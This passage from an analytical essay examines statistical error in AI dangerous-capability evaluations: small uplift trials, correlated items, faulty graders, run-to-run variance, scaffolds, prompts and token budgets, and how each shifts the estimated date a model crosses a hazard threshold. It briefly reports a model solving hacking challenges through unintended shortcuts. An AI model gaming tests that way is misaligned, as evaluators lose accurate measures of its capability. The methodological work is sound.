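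Uplift is the difference between the results of people with the model and people without it, so it contains the error of both groups. A trial with 12 people in one group and 6 in the other has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about one and a half times the standard deviation between people. In June, Anthropic reported a trial that compared seven chemists with Mythos 5 to three without it. An effect would have to be more than twice the standard deviation for that trial to have the same chance of detecting it.

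In the running example, suppose 10% of people succeed without a model, the success rate with a model follows the frontier curve, and the threshold is an uplift of 40 percentage points. Testing twelve people with the model and six without would give a date spread of about 13 months. If the 10% were known exactly, testing twelve people with the model would give a spread of 9.8 months.

Trials with small groups can also give conflicting results. In June, Anthropic had six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, plan a defense against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists were generalists, and two of them outperformed all three plant-disease specialists. Anthropic called the exercise its strongest single sign that the model might replace scarce experts. But if the generalist and specialist teams were equally good, generalists would take the top two places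 by luck one time in five, and the result is also compatible with a modest advantage for the specialists. In September, with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists, the two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams, though the graders could not reliably tell their work apart.

The exercises have since grown somewhat. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from two of them with 16 participants each. Thirteen participants in one and 14 in the other said they could not have finished in time without the model. The 95% Wilson interval for 13 out of 16 runs from 57% to 93%, and it should be wider if teammates influenced each other's answers.

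Having participants repeat the task can't make up for a small sample because, as Wang points out, people can't completely forget their previous thoughts, whereas a model has no memory of earlier attempts. A trial of a new model therefore needs new participants, and the analyst loses the precision that comes from testing successive models on the same items.

People's scores sometimes define the threshold as well. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, has given the same RNA design task to 57 people since 2018, and one of Anthropic's thresholds is the 75th percentile of their scores. With only 57 people, that score could plausibly fall anywhere from the 64th to the 86th percentile of the population they represent. Having models attempt the task more times doesn't reduce this error, which shifts the crossing date for every model in the same direction.

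### Related items

The formulas so far treat every item as separate evidence, but items often come in groups, such as several questions about one text, several flaws in one program, or several people on one team. If a model that solves one item in a group tends to solve the others, the group provides less evidence than the same number of unrelated items.

Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, which come from the social sciences:

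clustered error² = usual error² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

In this formula, s̄ is the overall score, and sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different items from the same group. The sum runs over all such pairs in both orders. When a model does better than average on both items, or worse on both, the product is positive and the error grows. The products roughly cancel if the scores within a group are unrelated, but if the model always passes or fails a group's items together, each group counts as a single item.

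Miller measured the effect with Anthropic's models on three ordinary benchmarks. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, the clustered error was 3.05 times the usual one. It was 1.88 times the usual one on MGSM, which consists of the same mathematics problems in several languages, and only 1.10 times on the reading test RACE-H. By the square-root rule, DROP's 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,030 unrelated ones, and MGSM's 2,500 give about as much as 710.

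For groups of equal size m, the correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two items in the same group. Suppose the invented test's 50 items are ten scenarios with five items each, and ρ is 0.5. The variance triples, so the 50 items give about as much information as 17 independent ones, and the date spread rises from 4.8 months to 8.3. If ρ were 1, the spread would be 10.7 months.

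Items in hazard tests are probably correlated to a considerable degree. In Anthropic's Firefox test, the prompt directs the model to begin with one of 50 crash categories, but the model also surveys the available crashes and picks one to develop. If one crash is especially easy to exploit, a model could return to it from many starting points, and the 50 categories would provide far fewer than 50 independent observations. Another Anthropic test has the model predict which of 1,000 altered virus shells will assemble properly. All are variants of the same kind of shell, so the test measures skill with that shell precisely, but skill at viral design in general much less precisely. In a trial that Anthropic ran in June, fifteen people worked in teams of three and produced five plans. All five had critical gaps, and with 0 successes out of 5, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate of plans without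 such gaps is 45%.

The correction itself needs data, because with only five or ten groups the estimate of how closely the items are related is very noisy. An evaluator with a handful of scenarios is probably better off treating each scenario as one item.

### Faulty items and graders

Some items have a wrong answer key, an impossible task or a grader that makes mistakes. One faulty item affects the score more in a smaller set, by up to 2 percentage points on a 50-item test and up to 8 on a 12-item test.

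Let a be the share of correct solutions that the grader rejects and b the share of failures that it accepts. A model with a true success rate of p then gets a score of:

measured score = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

If a is 10% and b is zero, the invented test's measured score reaches 50% when the true rate is 55.6%, so the crossing appears about a month late. If the values are swapped, it appears a month early. If both are 10%, the two shifts cancel at 50%, but the measured score rises only 80% as fast as the true one, so the date spread grows from 4.8 months to 6.0. More runs don't help, because the grader repeats the same mistakes, and neither do more items if the new ones are faulty just as often.

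Anthropic acknowledges that the automatic scoring in its DNA screening test can exclude approaches that might work and pass designs that would not produce a functioning virus, and it plans to drop the test. It had already dropped a set of short computational biology tasks in April because of concerns about the task descriptions and the scoring. In June it made very small changes to earlier scores for Claude Opus 4.8 after discovering that some tool calls had failed.

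Human judgment can reduce these errors but adds its own uncertainty. Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven hard challenges, two of them through a shortcut that the designers had not intended. Google DeepMind's experts read the transcripts, decided that the model could probably have solved both properly, and counted them. That seems right for an early warning. But on the invented test's curve, scores of 9 and 11 out of 12 are 5.6 months apart, and which score is counted depends on what the experts think the model would have done.

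A grader whose errors differ between models distorts a trend more than one that is equally wrong about all of them. In ExploitGym, a judge checks whether each successful attack used the intended flaw, and in Anthropic's results the model under test was its own judge. If newer models are stricter or more lenient judges than older ones, part of the measured change comes from the judging. With 869 items the sampling error is small, so a bias of even a few points would be larger than the usual interval covers.

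### Why the sets stay small

Experts have to write the items, and the harder the items are, the fewer people can write them. Google DeepMind worked with an outside company on challenges suited to professional hackers, and the newer set requires simulated environments where each stage of an attack leads to the next. Anthropic's two long virology tasks involved three outside organizations. Grading can also take experts' time. In the virus protocol trial, graders checked every submission against a 96-point scheme, and the 28 human participants in its three groups worked up to 448 hours in total.

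Laboratory work takes longer still. When Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro, it considered preliminary results from a randomized trial of whether language models help novices do biological laboratory work, but the participants had used earlier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such a trial may be the most realistic evidence available, but its results can arrive after a newer model has replaced the one it tested. Online studies are much easier to enlarge. Google DeepMind recruited 610 people through an internet platform to test whether its models could manipulate opinions. That sample was large enough to detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation between people who talked to a chatbot and people who read flashcards.

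Secrecy also limits the size of test sets. Dyno has never published the sequences in its tests, which gives Anthropic confidence that models did not see them in training. But a company that keeps its items secret can't ask the public to contribute more or to find the faulty ones. A detailed question about biological weapons, with a correct answer, may also be dangerous to publish.

Developers also discard items as models improve. Anthropic has left out biology tests on which Claude Opus 4.5 already scored near the top, and it retired CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, for the same reason. Google DeepMind retired its other cybersecurity tests because they added little to the main set. The replacements are harder and start small, and older models have no scores on them unless someone tests them retroactively. This makes a crossing harder to date, because each score is noisy and there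 are fewer models through which to draw a trend line. These constraints explain why developers with very large budgets still rely on a dozen challenges.

### One success on a very hard task

Small test sets may matter less when the items are very hard, because a single success may then be stronger evidence of capability than a hundred correct multiple-choice answers. A model can guess some multiple-choice answers correctly, but it can't produce a working attack on a secure network by guessing. Many cyber tests rule out guessing by requiring the model to retrieve a secret that the computer generates anew for each run.

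Wang grants that if a model solved an important open problem, nobody would object that the sample size was one. But such a success is so informative only because it was so unlikely beforehand, so the evaluator should expect a failure, which would provide almost no information. An item that a model has a 1% chance of solving yields at most 0.08 bits of information on average, while an item with even odds yields up to 1 bit, so it takes about a dozen items of the first kind to match one of the second. If models regularly solve some of the hard items and fail others, those items are not exceptional, and the ordinary statistical standards apply.

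I find no way around this for thresholds that refer to a rate.

One success in 20 items is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 22%, using a one-sided 95% bound at each end. On the invented test's curve, those two rates are 20 months apart.

Some thresholds, though, such as OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, depend partly on whether a model can do something at all. One verified success then sets a latest possible date for the crossing, however small the test was. Failures do not set an earliest date, because the model might have succeeded on the next item or with a better scaffold. A small set of very hard tasks can therefore show that a crossing has happened, but it gives a poor estimate of when, and earlier failures on it are weak evidence of safety.

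Wang suggests getting more information out of each item. Human interviewers also use few questions, but they watch how a candidate reaches the answer, whereas a typical AI test records only whether the model succeeded after hours of work. The transcript review at Google DeepMind was a step in this direction. Evaluators could also record how far a model gets in a simulated attack with several stages. A model that usually reaches the last stage but never completes an attack is presumably much closer to crossing the threshold than one that fails at the start, yet both would score 0 out of 13.

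## Run-to-run variation

The date spreads for the invented test already include run-to-run error. Running the same items more times reduces this error and usually costs much less than adding new items. The benefit depends on the share of variance that comes from the runs, which ranges from about 5% to 70% in published measurements.

### Why the same model gives different results

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. Lowering a setting called temperature favors the more likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely one.

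Models often produce different text from the same prompt even at temperature 0, which should make the output the same every time. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers also process requests from many users together. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes an argument by He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab that the number of requests processed together can change how the server does the calculation. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the number of other users' requests can therefore affect which one the model writes. The hardware can also affect the output, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that users often can't control which hardware they get.

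Engineers can remove this source of variation. Thinking Machines Lab wrote low-level programs whose arithmetic does not depend on the other requests. With these programs, a small open model gave identical output in 1,000 repeated runs, but throughput fell by about 61.5%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

Small differences grow when a model works as an agent, because it reads its own earlier text and the output of its tools before each step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs at temperature 0 in which the open model Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a web framework. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one began "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The other searched a whole directory, found the right place and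 succeeded.

### Sixty thousand attempts at 500 tasks

That example comes from an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to check a model's fixes for 500 real software issues. Bjarnason and colleagues combined three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures into twelve configurations, and ran each one ten times on all 500 tasks.

Each configuration's lowest and highest scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. This gap tends to widen with more runs, so the standard deviation better measures the error in a single run. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

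Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the standard deviation for any pair of model and scaffold, and increased it for several. It also lowered some scores. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, averaged 31.4% at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0 with the same scaffold. Those two scores are 2.5 months apart on the invented test's curve, so an evaluator who uses temperature 0 may date a crossing months late without getting more repeatable results.

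Scores on the invented test rise 5.8 points a month, so a standard deviation of 1.5 points corresponds to about eight days, and the date spread is 1.0 month. All of this is run-to-run error, because the 500 tasks never changed. On a 50-item test with the same variation per item, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points and the date spread 3.2 months. That is the entire spread if the threshold refers to the score on those particular 50 items, and averaging ten runs would reduce it to 1.0 month. If the threshold refers to the wider population of tasks, the evaluator would also have to add the error from sampling items.

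Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement between agents takes about nine runs per agent at the median standard deviation. Nine runs would establish that one agent is better on these 500 tasks, but not that it is better at software issues in general.

Variation between runs also makes the crossing date depend on how many attempts the threshold allows. With the more elaborate scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. On the invented test's curve, scores take 4.5 months to rise from 15.5% to 34.4% and another 3.3 months to reach 52.9%. A threshold for cyberattacks might reasonably count any success, while a threshold for replacing human researchers might require reliability. Unless the threshold specifies the number of attempts, evaluators with the same data can disagree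 about the date by months.

### Splitting the variance

Miller's formula for n items with K runs each, (V + R/K)/n, rests on the law of total variance. This law splits the variance of a single right-or-wrong result into an item part, V, and a run part, R:

p(1 − p) = V + R

If pᵢ is the model's long-run success rate on item i, then p is the average of these rates, V is their variance and R is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Items the model always solves or always fails add nothing to R, and items it solves half the time add the most. Wang calls the part from V data noise and the part from R prediction noise.

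For a fixed-test target, V drops out and the variance of the score is R/(nK).

The two parts always add up to p(1 − p), so a change that makes runs more alike without changing the average score moves variance from R to V. A perfectly repeatable server would remove the error when the target is the score on a fixed test, but a single pass through the test would be no more informative about the whole class of tasks. When Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the run part was larger at temperature 0.8 and the item part was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

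Evaluators sometimes treat every run as a new item. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) does this in one formula, which divides p(1 − p) by the total number of runs, although it gives the two-part formula a little later. Suppose a model attempts each of the invented test's 50 items ten times, and V and R are equal. Treating the 500 runs as separate items gives a date spread of 1.5 months. The correct spread is 3.6 months for a population target and 1.1 months for a fixed-test target.

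*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this mistake with 16 models, 99 recent programming problems and five runs per problem. For the typical model, the shortcut's interval was about half the correct width for estimating performance on new problems of the same kind, and about twice the correct width for estimating performance on those 99 problems.

With one run per item, an evaluator can't separate V from R. They can still compute the interval for a population target, which needs only the total, but not the interval for a fixed-test target. With two or more runs per item, they can estimate both V and R. The estimate of R is the average over items of p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) × K/(K − 1), where p̂ᵢ is the share of the K runs that solved item i.

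Estimating V takes more care, because luck in the runs makes the items look more different than they are. The variance of the observed rates p̂ᵢ is about V + R/K, so the evaluator has to subtract R/K. With two runs per item and V equal to R, skipping this step makes the estimate of V 50% too large. The error can be larger when comparing models. Wang drew five answers per question from a much larger set for MATH500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, and found that the uncorrected estimates were off by about 70%.

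### Comparing two models and dating a crossing

Wang measured both parts for many pairs of models and found that the run part is typically larger. On MATH500, with about 1,000 answers per question, the standard error from runs was around twice the standard error from items. The ratio was about six for two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified.

These results describe the difference between two models on the same items, where most of the variation from the choice of items cancels. The variation between runs doesn't cancel, because it is independent for each model, so repeating runs is very effective in comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by about 8 points for a significant result with one run per item, but by only 2 to 4 points with enough runs.

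In the running example, suppose an evaluator wants to measure the gap between two similar models on the curve. By Wang's rule of thumb, the variance of the difference between their scores is about p(1 − p)/n. With 50 items and one run each, the 95% interval for the gap is therefore 4.8 months wide near a score of 50%. If the run error is twice the item error, as on MATH500, unlimited runs would reduce the width to 2.1 months. The narrower interval helps an analyst who needs the slope of a trend.

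When a model is compared with a fixed threshold, there is no second model whose score could cancel out the difficulty of the items. How much repeated runs help in this case depends on how success rates vary across items. Wang found that these rates approximately follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the model's average success rate. When p is 50%, the distribution is U-shaped, with a fifth of the items below a 10% success rate and another fifth above 90%.

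The variance of a Beta distribution with parameters a and b is ab/((a + b)²(a + b + 1)). Setting a = p and b = 1 − p makes a + b equal to 1, so:

V = p(1 − p)/2

R is the rest of p(1 − p), which is also p(1 − p)/2. Wang's calculation for pairs gives the same result, since the run variance of the difference is p(1 − p) and each model contributes half.

The two parts are therefore equal for one model. Unlimited runs would remove R and halve the variance, cutting the standard error by about 29% (1 − 1/√2). On the 50-item test, this would reduce the date spread for a population target from 4.8 months to 3.4. For a fixed-test target, the spread is 3.4 months with one run, 1.1 months with ten and 0.3 months with a hundred.

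### How consistent real models are

The 29% figure is only as accurate as the Beta description, which also predicts how often repeated runs of an item should agree. For a model that averages 50%, six runs should all succeed or all fail on 45% of items. For a model that averages 80%, they should do so on 64% of items.

METR's data contain far more agreement than that. Nguyen and Fithian grouped the runs by model and task and found that 83% of the groups were all successes or all failures. With six runs per group, the Beta description predicts that much agreement only for models with an average success rate of about 8% or 92%. METR ran each model around eight times per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and the description predicts even less agreement for eight runs.

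The agents on SWE-bench Verified were also more consistent than the Beta description predicts. Devstral-2, an open model that averaged 63.5%, solved 49% of the tasks in all five attempts, compared with a predicted 38%. DeepSWE-preview was closer to its prediction, solving 15.5% of the tasks in all five attempts, compared with a predicted 13%.

Nguyen and Fithian compared the 83% with the share of sets that would be unanimous if every run were an independent draw, with the chance of success given by the model's time-horizon curve. That share is about 60%. It is this high because many tasks are very easy or very hard for a given model. Six runs that each have a 99% chance of success all agree 94% of the time, while six runs that each have a 50% chance all agree only 3% of the time.

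The gap between 60% and 83% could have two causes. Tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty, so that a model with a predicted 50% chance of success always solves some of them and never solves others. Or the runs of a task may share a problem, such as a faulty server, that pushes them all towards the same result. The 60% figure assumes that runs are independent given the curve, and either cause would break that assumption, so the gap alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

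The 83% also limits R, whatever the distribution of success rates, because only the other 17% of sets, which contain both successes and failures, contribute to it. By the formula for R, a mixed set of six runs contributes between 0.17, when one run differs from the other five, and 0.30, when the runs split evenly. The average over all sets is therefore between 0.03 and 0.05. If this average holds for a model that solves half the tasks, the run part is 11% to 20% of that model's total variance of 0.25. Unlimited runs would then cut the standard error by only 6% to 11%.

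Extra runs add so little information because most of them repeat the result of the first. The runs of an item are related results, so the correction for related items also applies to them. For a population target, K runs of an item provide as much information as K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) separate items with one run each, where ρ = V/(V + R). At METR's level of agreement between runs, six runs are equivalent to 1.1 to 1.2 items. Nguyen and Fithian include a similar correlation in their preferred model, which gives each run less weight when a task has many runs. METR accounts for the correlation in its published intervals by resampling groups of related tasks, then tasks, then runs.

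Zhou and colleagues measured the parts of the variance directly. For the typical model in their study, the run-to-run part was 25% of the variance, and unlimited runs would have narrowed the model's interval by 14%. The interval for the most variable model would have narrowed by 23%. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, which is lower than many evaluators use, and they note that a test with more problems of medium difficulty would have a larger run-to-run part.

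The run part can be much larger. Mustahsan and colleagues made 64 runs per question on GAIA, a test of assistants that search the web and use other tools. On the 26 hardest questions, GPT-4o averaged 6.6%, and the run part made up 70% of the variance. GPT-5 averaged 44.2% on the same questions, and the run part made up 37%. Some of that variation may come from the language model that judged the answers, and some from a two-minute time limit, since questions that timed out counted as failures.

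The next table applies each of these shares to the invented test, with 50 items and a 50% threshold. With one run per item, the date spread for a population target is 4.8 months in every row.

| Source of the run part | Run part, as a share of the variance | Population target, unlimited runs (months) | Fixed-test target, one run (months) | Fixed-test target, ten runs (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
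| Wang, Beta description | 50% | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Nguyen and Fithian, METR's runs | 11% to 20% | 4.3 to 4.5 | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Zhou and colleagues, typical model | 25% | 4.1 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, GPT-5 on hard questions | 37% | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, GPT-4o on hard questions | 70% | 2.6 | 4.0 | 1.3 |

The last row is an extreme case, because GPT-4o was far from 50% on those questions. But tests of dangerous capabilities probably have a larger run part than METR's suite, which includes very short tasks that recent models almost always solve. Developers of dangerous-capability tests tend to discard easy items and keep those that models sometimes solve. It seems reasonable to expect repeated runs to reduce the spread for a population target by 15% to 30%, or about one month for the 50-item test. Adding roughly 20 to 50 new items with one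 run each would give the same reduction, so the better choice depends on what items and runs cost.

### Runs launched together

The formulas assume that runs of the same item are independent given the item's difficulty. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, considers runs launched in one batch the most plausible exception, because they share infrastructure and may follow nearly the same path if the model's output hardly varies. An overloaded server or a broken download link could make every run in a batch fail on an item the model would normally solve.

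If c is the correlation between such runs, the run part of the variance is R(1 + (K − 1)c)/K instead of R/K. As the number of runs in the batch grows, this approaches cR instead of zero. Suppose c is 0.1 and the item and run parts are equal. For a fixed-test target on the 50-item test, ten runs then give a date spread of 1.5 months instead of 1.1, and adding more runs to that batch can't bring the spread below 1.1. The correlation affects a population target much less. With unlimited runs, its spread is 3.6 months instead of 3.4.

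Complete agreement between runs can therefore mislead an evaluator who wants to know a model's score on a fixed test. The runs may agree because the model always solves some items and always fails the rest, in which case one run is almost enough to determine the score. But they may also agree because they happened to share some condition, and a second batch of runs could then give a different score.

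Zhao looked for this effect in METR's data by treating runs that started close together as one batch. For tasks with runs in several batches, Zhao compared how often two runs both succeeded when they came from the same batch and when they came from different batches. The extra correlation within batches was −0.04 in METR's newer data, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.09, and 0.01 in the older data, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.12.

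This suggests that differences between tasks explain most of the agreement in METR's runs. A modest batch effect is still possible, because the test would have detected a true correlation of 0.1 only 5% to 13% of the time. A correlation of that size would matter for a fixed-test target, as the example above shows.

An accident can also affect many items in the same run, and adding items does not average out such an accident. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) contains a possible example. In 23 full runs of LiveMCPBench, a test of 95 tasks that require tools, one configuration scored between 57.9% and 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If results on different tasks were independent, the expected standard deviation would be at most 4.7 points, and it would be 3.3 if differences between tasks accounted for half of the variance. Chance could explain the gap between 5.4 and 4.7,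 but hardly the gap between 5.4 and 3.3. Either success on almost every task depended largely on luck, or something moved many results together. Luck may have played a large role, because a language model wrote new grading criteria for every run and then applied them.

*HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well models operate particle physics software, has a scorer that always gives the same output the same score. Its developers ran ten models on their own machines, five times each. The number of tasks a model passed, out of 28, had a standard deviation across runs of 0.94 on average, or 3.4 percentage points. At the invented test's pace near 50%, that corresponds to a spread of 2.3 months in the crossing date. The spread for LiveMCPBench is 3.7 months, even though it has more than three times as many tasks.

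An evaluator can guard against accidents that affect a whole batch of runs by spreading the runs over several days and servers, at little extra cost. The average then includes several independent batches, and the evaluator can estimate the size of the batch effect from the differences between them.

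## Prompts, scaffolds and computing setups

Evaluators can measure how much the prompt, the scaffold or the token budget affects scores by changing one of them while keeping the model and the test items the same. Repeating the test on more days and servers cannot show these effects if every run uses the same prompt, scaffold and budget. In published experiments that varied one of them, scores changed by a fraction of a point to tens of points. On the invented test's curve, changes of that size would move the estimated crossing date by a day or two to many months.

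### Wording and answer format

Early language models could be very sensitive to how a prompt was formatted. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the formatting and found that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model, changed by up to 76 percentage points. Larger models were still sensitive. How well a format worked for one model was also a poor guide to how well it would work for another, so an arbitrary choice of format could determine which model scored higher.

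Part of this sensitivity came from the scoring. Many tests marked some correct answers wrong because they looked for an exact form of answer or compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed options. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the accuracy of the open model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

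An average score can stay stable even when results on individual questions change. Human graders checked a sample of the answers, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, all 12 templates led to the same verdict for only 52% of the questions, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out in the average.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They altered the prompts in ways that almost never changed the correct answer. The table shows average scores on the unaltered prompts and the change in points for some of the alterations.

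| Prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.6% | 74.0% |
| Typos | −4.3 | −9.3 |
| Extra spaces within the text | −6.5 | −4.5 |
| Quotation marks at both ends | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| Spaces at both ends | +1.5 | +0.8 |
| Different sentence structure | −0.4 | −5.7 |

The typos are much worse than anything in a normal test, because the software could alter about half of the words. The marks at the ends of the prompt are closer to the arbitrary choices that evaluators make. For Opus 4.5, scores with quotation marks and with spaces differ by 3.3 points, which is equivalent to 0.9 months at that score on the invented test's curve.

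GPT-5's losses may be larger than usual because Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning. For Opus 4.5, though, step-by-step reasoning only reduced the average loss across three of the alterations from 2.8 points to 2.4. Hua and colleagues' objection may also apply to some of the losses, since Brittlebench counts an answer only if its letter is inside a special tag.

Leading models therefore no longer seem to show differences of 76 points, but those released in late 2025 still showed differences of a few points. Smaller open models remain more sensitive to prompt changes. Quotation marks lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 21.6 points, and a single alteration changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

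Prompts affect scores on hacking tests too. A group of government AI institutes tried different prompts on two unnamed models, with ten runs per task. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the 79 tasks of the Intercode benchmark, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered one model's score from 67.5% to 62.0%, and adding a worked example lowered the other's from 56.5% to 50.8%. Each drop corresponds to about a month on the invented test's curve. Both changes are standard ways to improve a prompt, so an evaluator could easily adopt them without checking their effect.

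### One model, two scaffolds

Changing the scaffold can affect scores much more than the prompt changes did on Intercode. In the SWE-bench Verified experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks with a minimal scaffold and 34.9% with a more elaborate one, R2E-Gym. The standard deviation between runs was at most 1.5 percentage points, so chance variation cannot explain the gap.

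On the invented test's curve, the two scores are 5.1 months apart, which is more than the full 4.8-month spread in dates from testing on only 50 items. With a 50% threshold, an evaluator using the minimal scaffold would conclude that the crossing was 2.4 months ago, while one using R2E-Gym would expect it in 2.7 months.

One possible cause is the limit on tool calls, which was 500 per run with the minimal scaffold and 100 with R2E-Gym. R2E-Gym, the more elaborate scaffold, seems to have made Devstral-2 unreliable rather than incapable. With R2E-Gym at temperature 0, the model solved 35.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, but it solved about 60% at least once in five attempts.

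Neither scaffold was better for every model. Qwen3-32B scored 16.4% with the minimal scaffold and 23.9% with R2E-Gym, a difference of 2.0 months in favor of R2E-Gym. The choice of scaffold also changes the apparent progress between two models. Devstral-2 led DeepSWE-preview by 32 points (5.8 months on the curve) with the minimal scaffold, but by half a point (about three days) with R2E-Gym.

METR found smaller differences when it moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran five models on the same older set of tasks in both systems. The last column of the next table converts each difference into days, using METR's doubling time of 131 days.

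| Model | Time horizon with Vivaria (minutes) | Time horizon with Inspect (minutes) | Effect of using Inspect on the estimated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 81 days later |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 10 days earlier |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 35 days later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | 56 days earlier |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 13 days later |

Some of these differences come from run-to-run error. When METR compared the scores task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. METR concluded that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts. On METR's newer set of tasks, o3's horizon was almost the same with both systems, at 116 and 119 minutes.

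Commercial scaffolds did not clearly help. METR (2026) compared its general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI optimized for their own models. Across many random resamples of the results, Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer time horizon than METR's scaffold in 50.7% of resamples, and Codex did so for GPT-5 in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the comparison could easily have missed a modest one.

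METR had not tried GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that might work better with Codex, but doubted that it would more than double the horizon. A doubling would still move the crossing date by 131 days. The commercial products had no advantage, METR suggested, because they mostly serve people who check in on the work, whereas the model works alone on METR's tasks. GPT-5 with Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user.

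### Token budgets

A model that runs out of tokens fails the item, even if it would have succeeded with more. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave models from 2025 and 2026 far larger token budgets than most published tests allow, let them submit repeated answers, and recorded how the success rate rose with token use.

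| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Around the middle of the invented test's curve, a gain of 11.7 points corresponds to 2.0 months. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models. Gains were smaller on the two programming benchmarks, partly because their usual budgets were already large.

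The hacking results are the most relevant to dangerous capabilities. On 71 challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, the largest budget in the experiment. On a simulated 32-step network attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The scores at those budgets are therefore minimum estimates of what the models could do with more tokens.

Feedback on submitted answers also affects scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when it did not. Someone who asks a model an obscure factual question would not realistically get this feedback, but a hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked.

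In other experiments, larger token budgets made little difference. METR quadrupled the budget for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, from 8 million tokens to 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed. Seah and colleagues doubled theirs from 2.5 million to 5 million and gained almost no successes. One of their models often gave up early, and the other tended to repeat plans that had already failed, so neither made good use of the extra tokens. A stronger model might have done so, which is why an evaluator who finds that a budget is large enough for one generation of models has to check it again for the next.

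### Machine limits and faulty environments

A model working as an agent also needs memory, processing power and time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work on the command line. Engineers ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold under six resource settings. The strictest stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and the loosest had no limit.

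The score was 6 points higher without limits than under the strictest setting. Near 50% on the invented test's curve, this difference corresponds to 1.0 month, about the same as the effect of the prompt changes on Intercode.

Raising the limits to three times the recommended level cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1% but did not significantly change the score, because the model would have failed most of those tasks anyway. Removing the limits raised the score by almost another 4 points, mainly because the model could use methods that need a lot of memory. On one task, for example, some models start by installing a large collection of statistical software, which uses up the memory under strict limits, while others write the necessary mathematics themselves and are unaffected.

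The size of the effect depends on the test. On 227 SWE-bench problems, five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, equivalent to about eight days on the curve. Anthropic also noticed that scores vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, but did not measure this variation.

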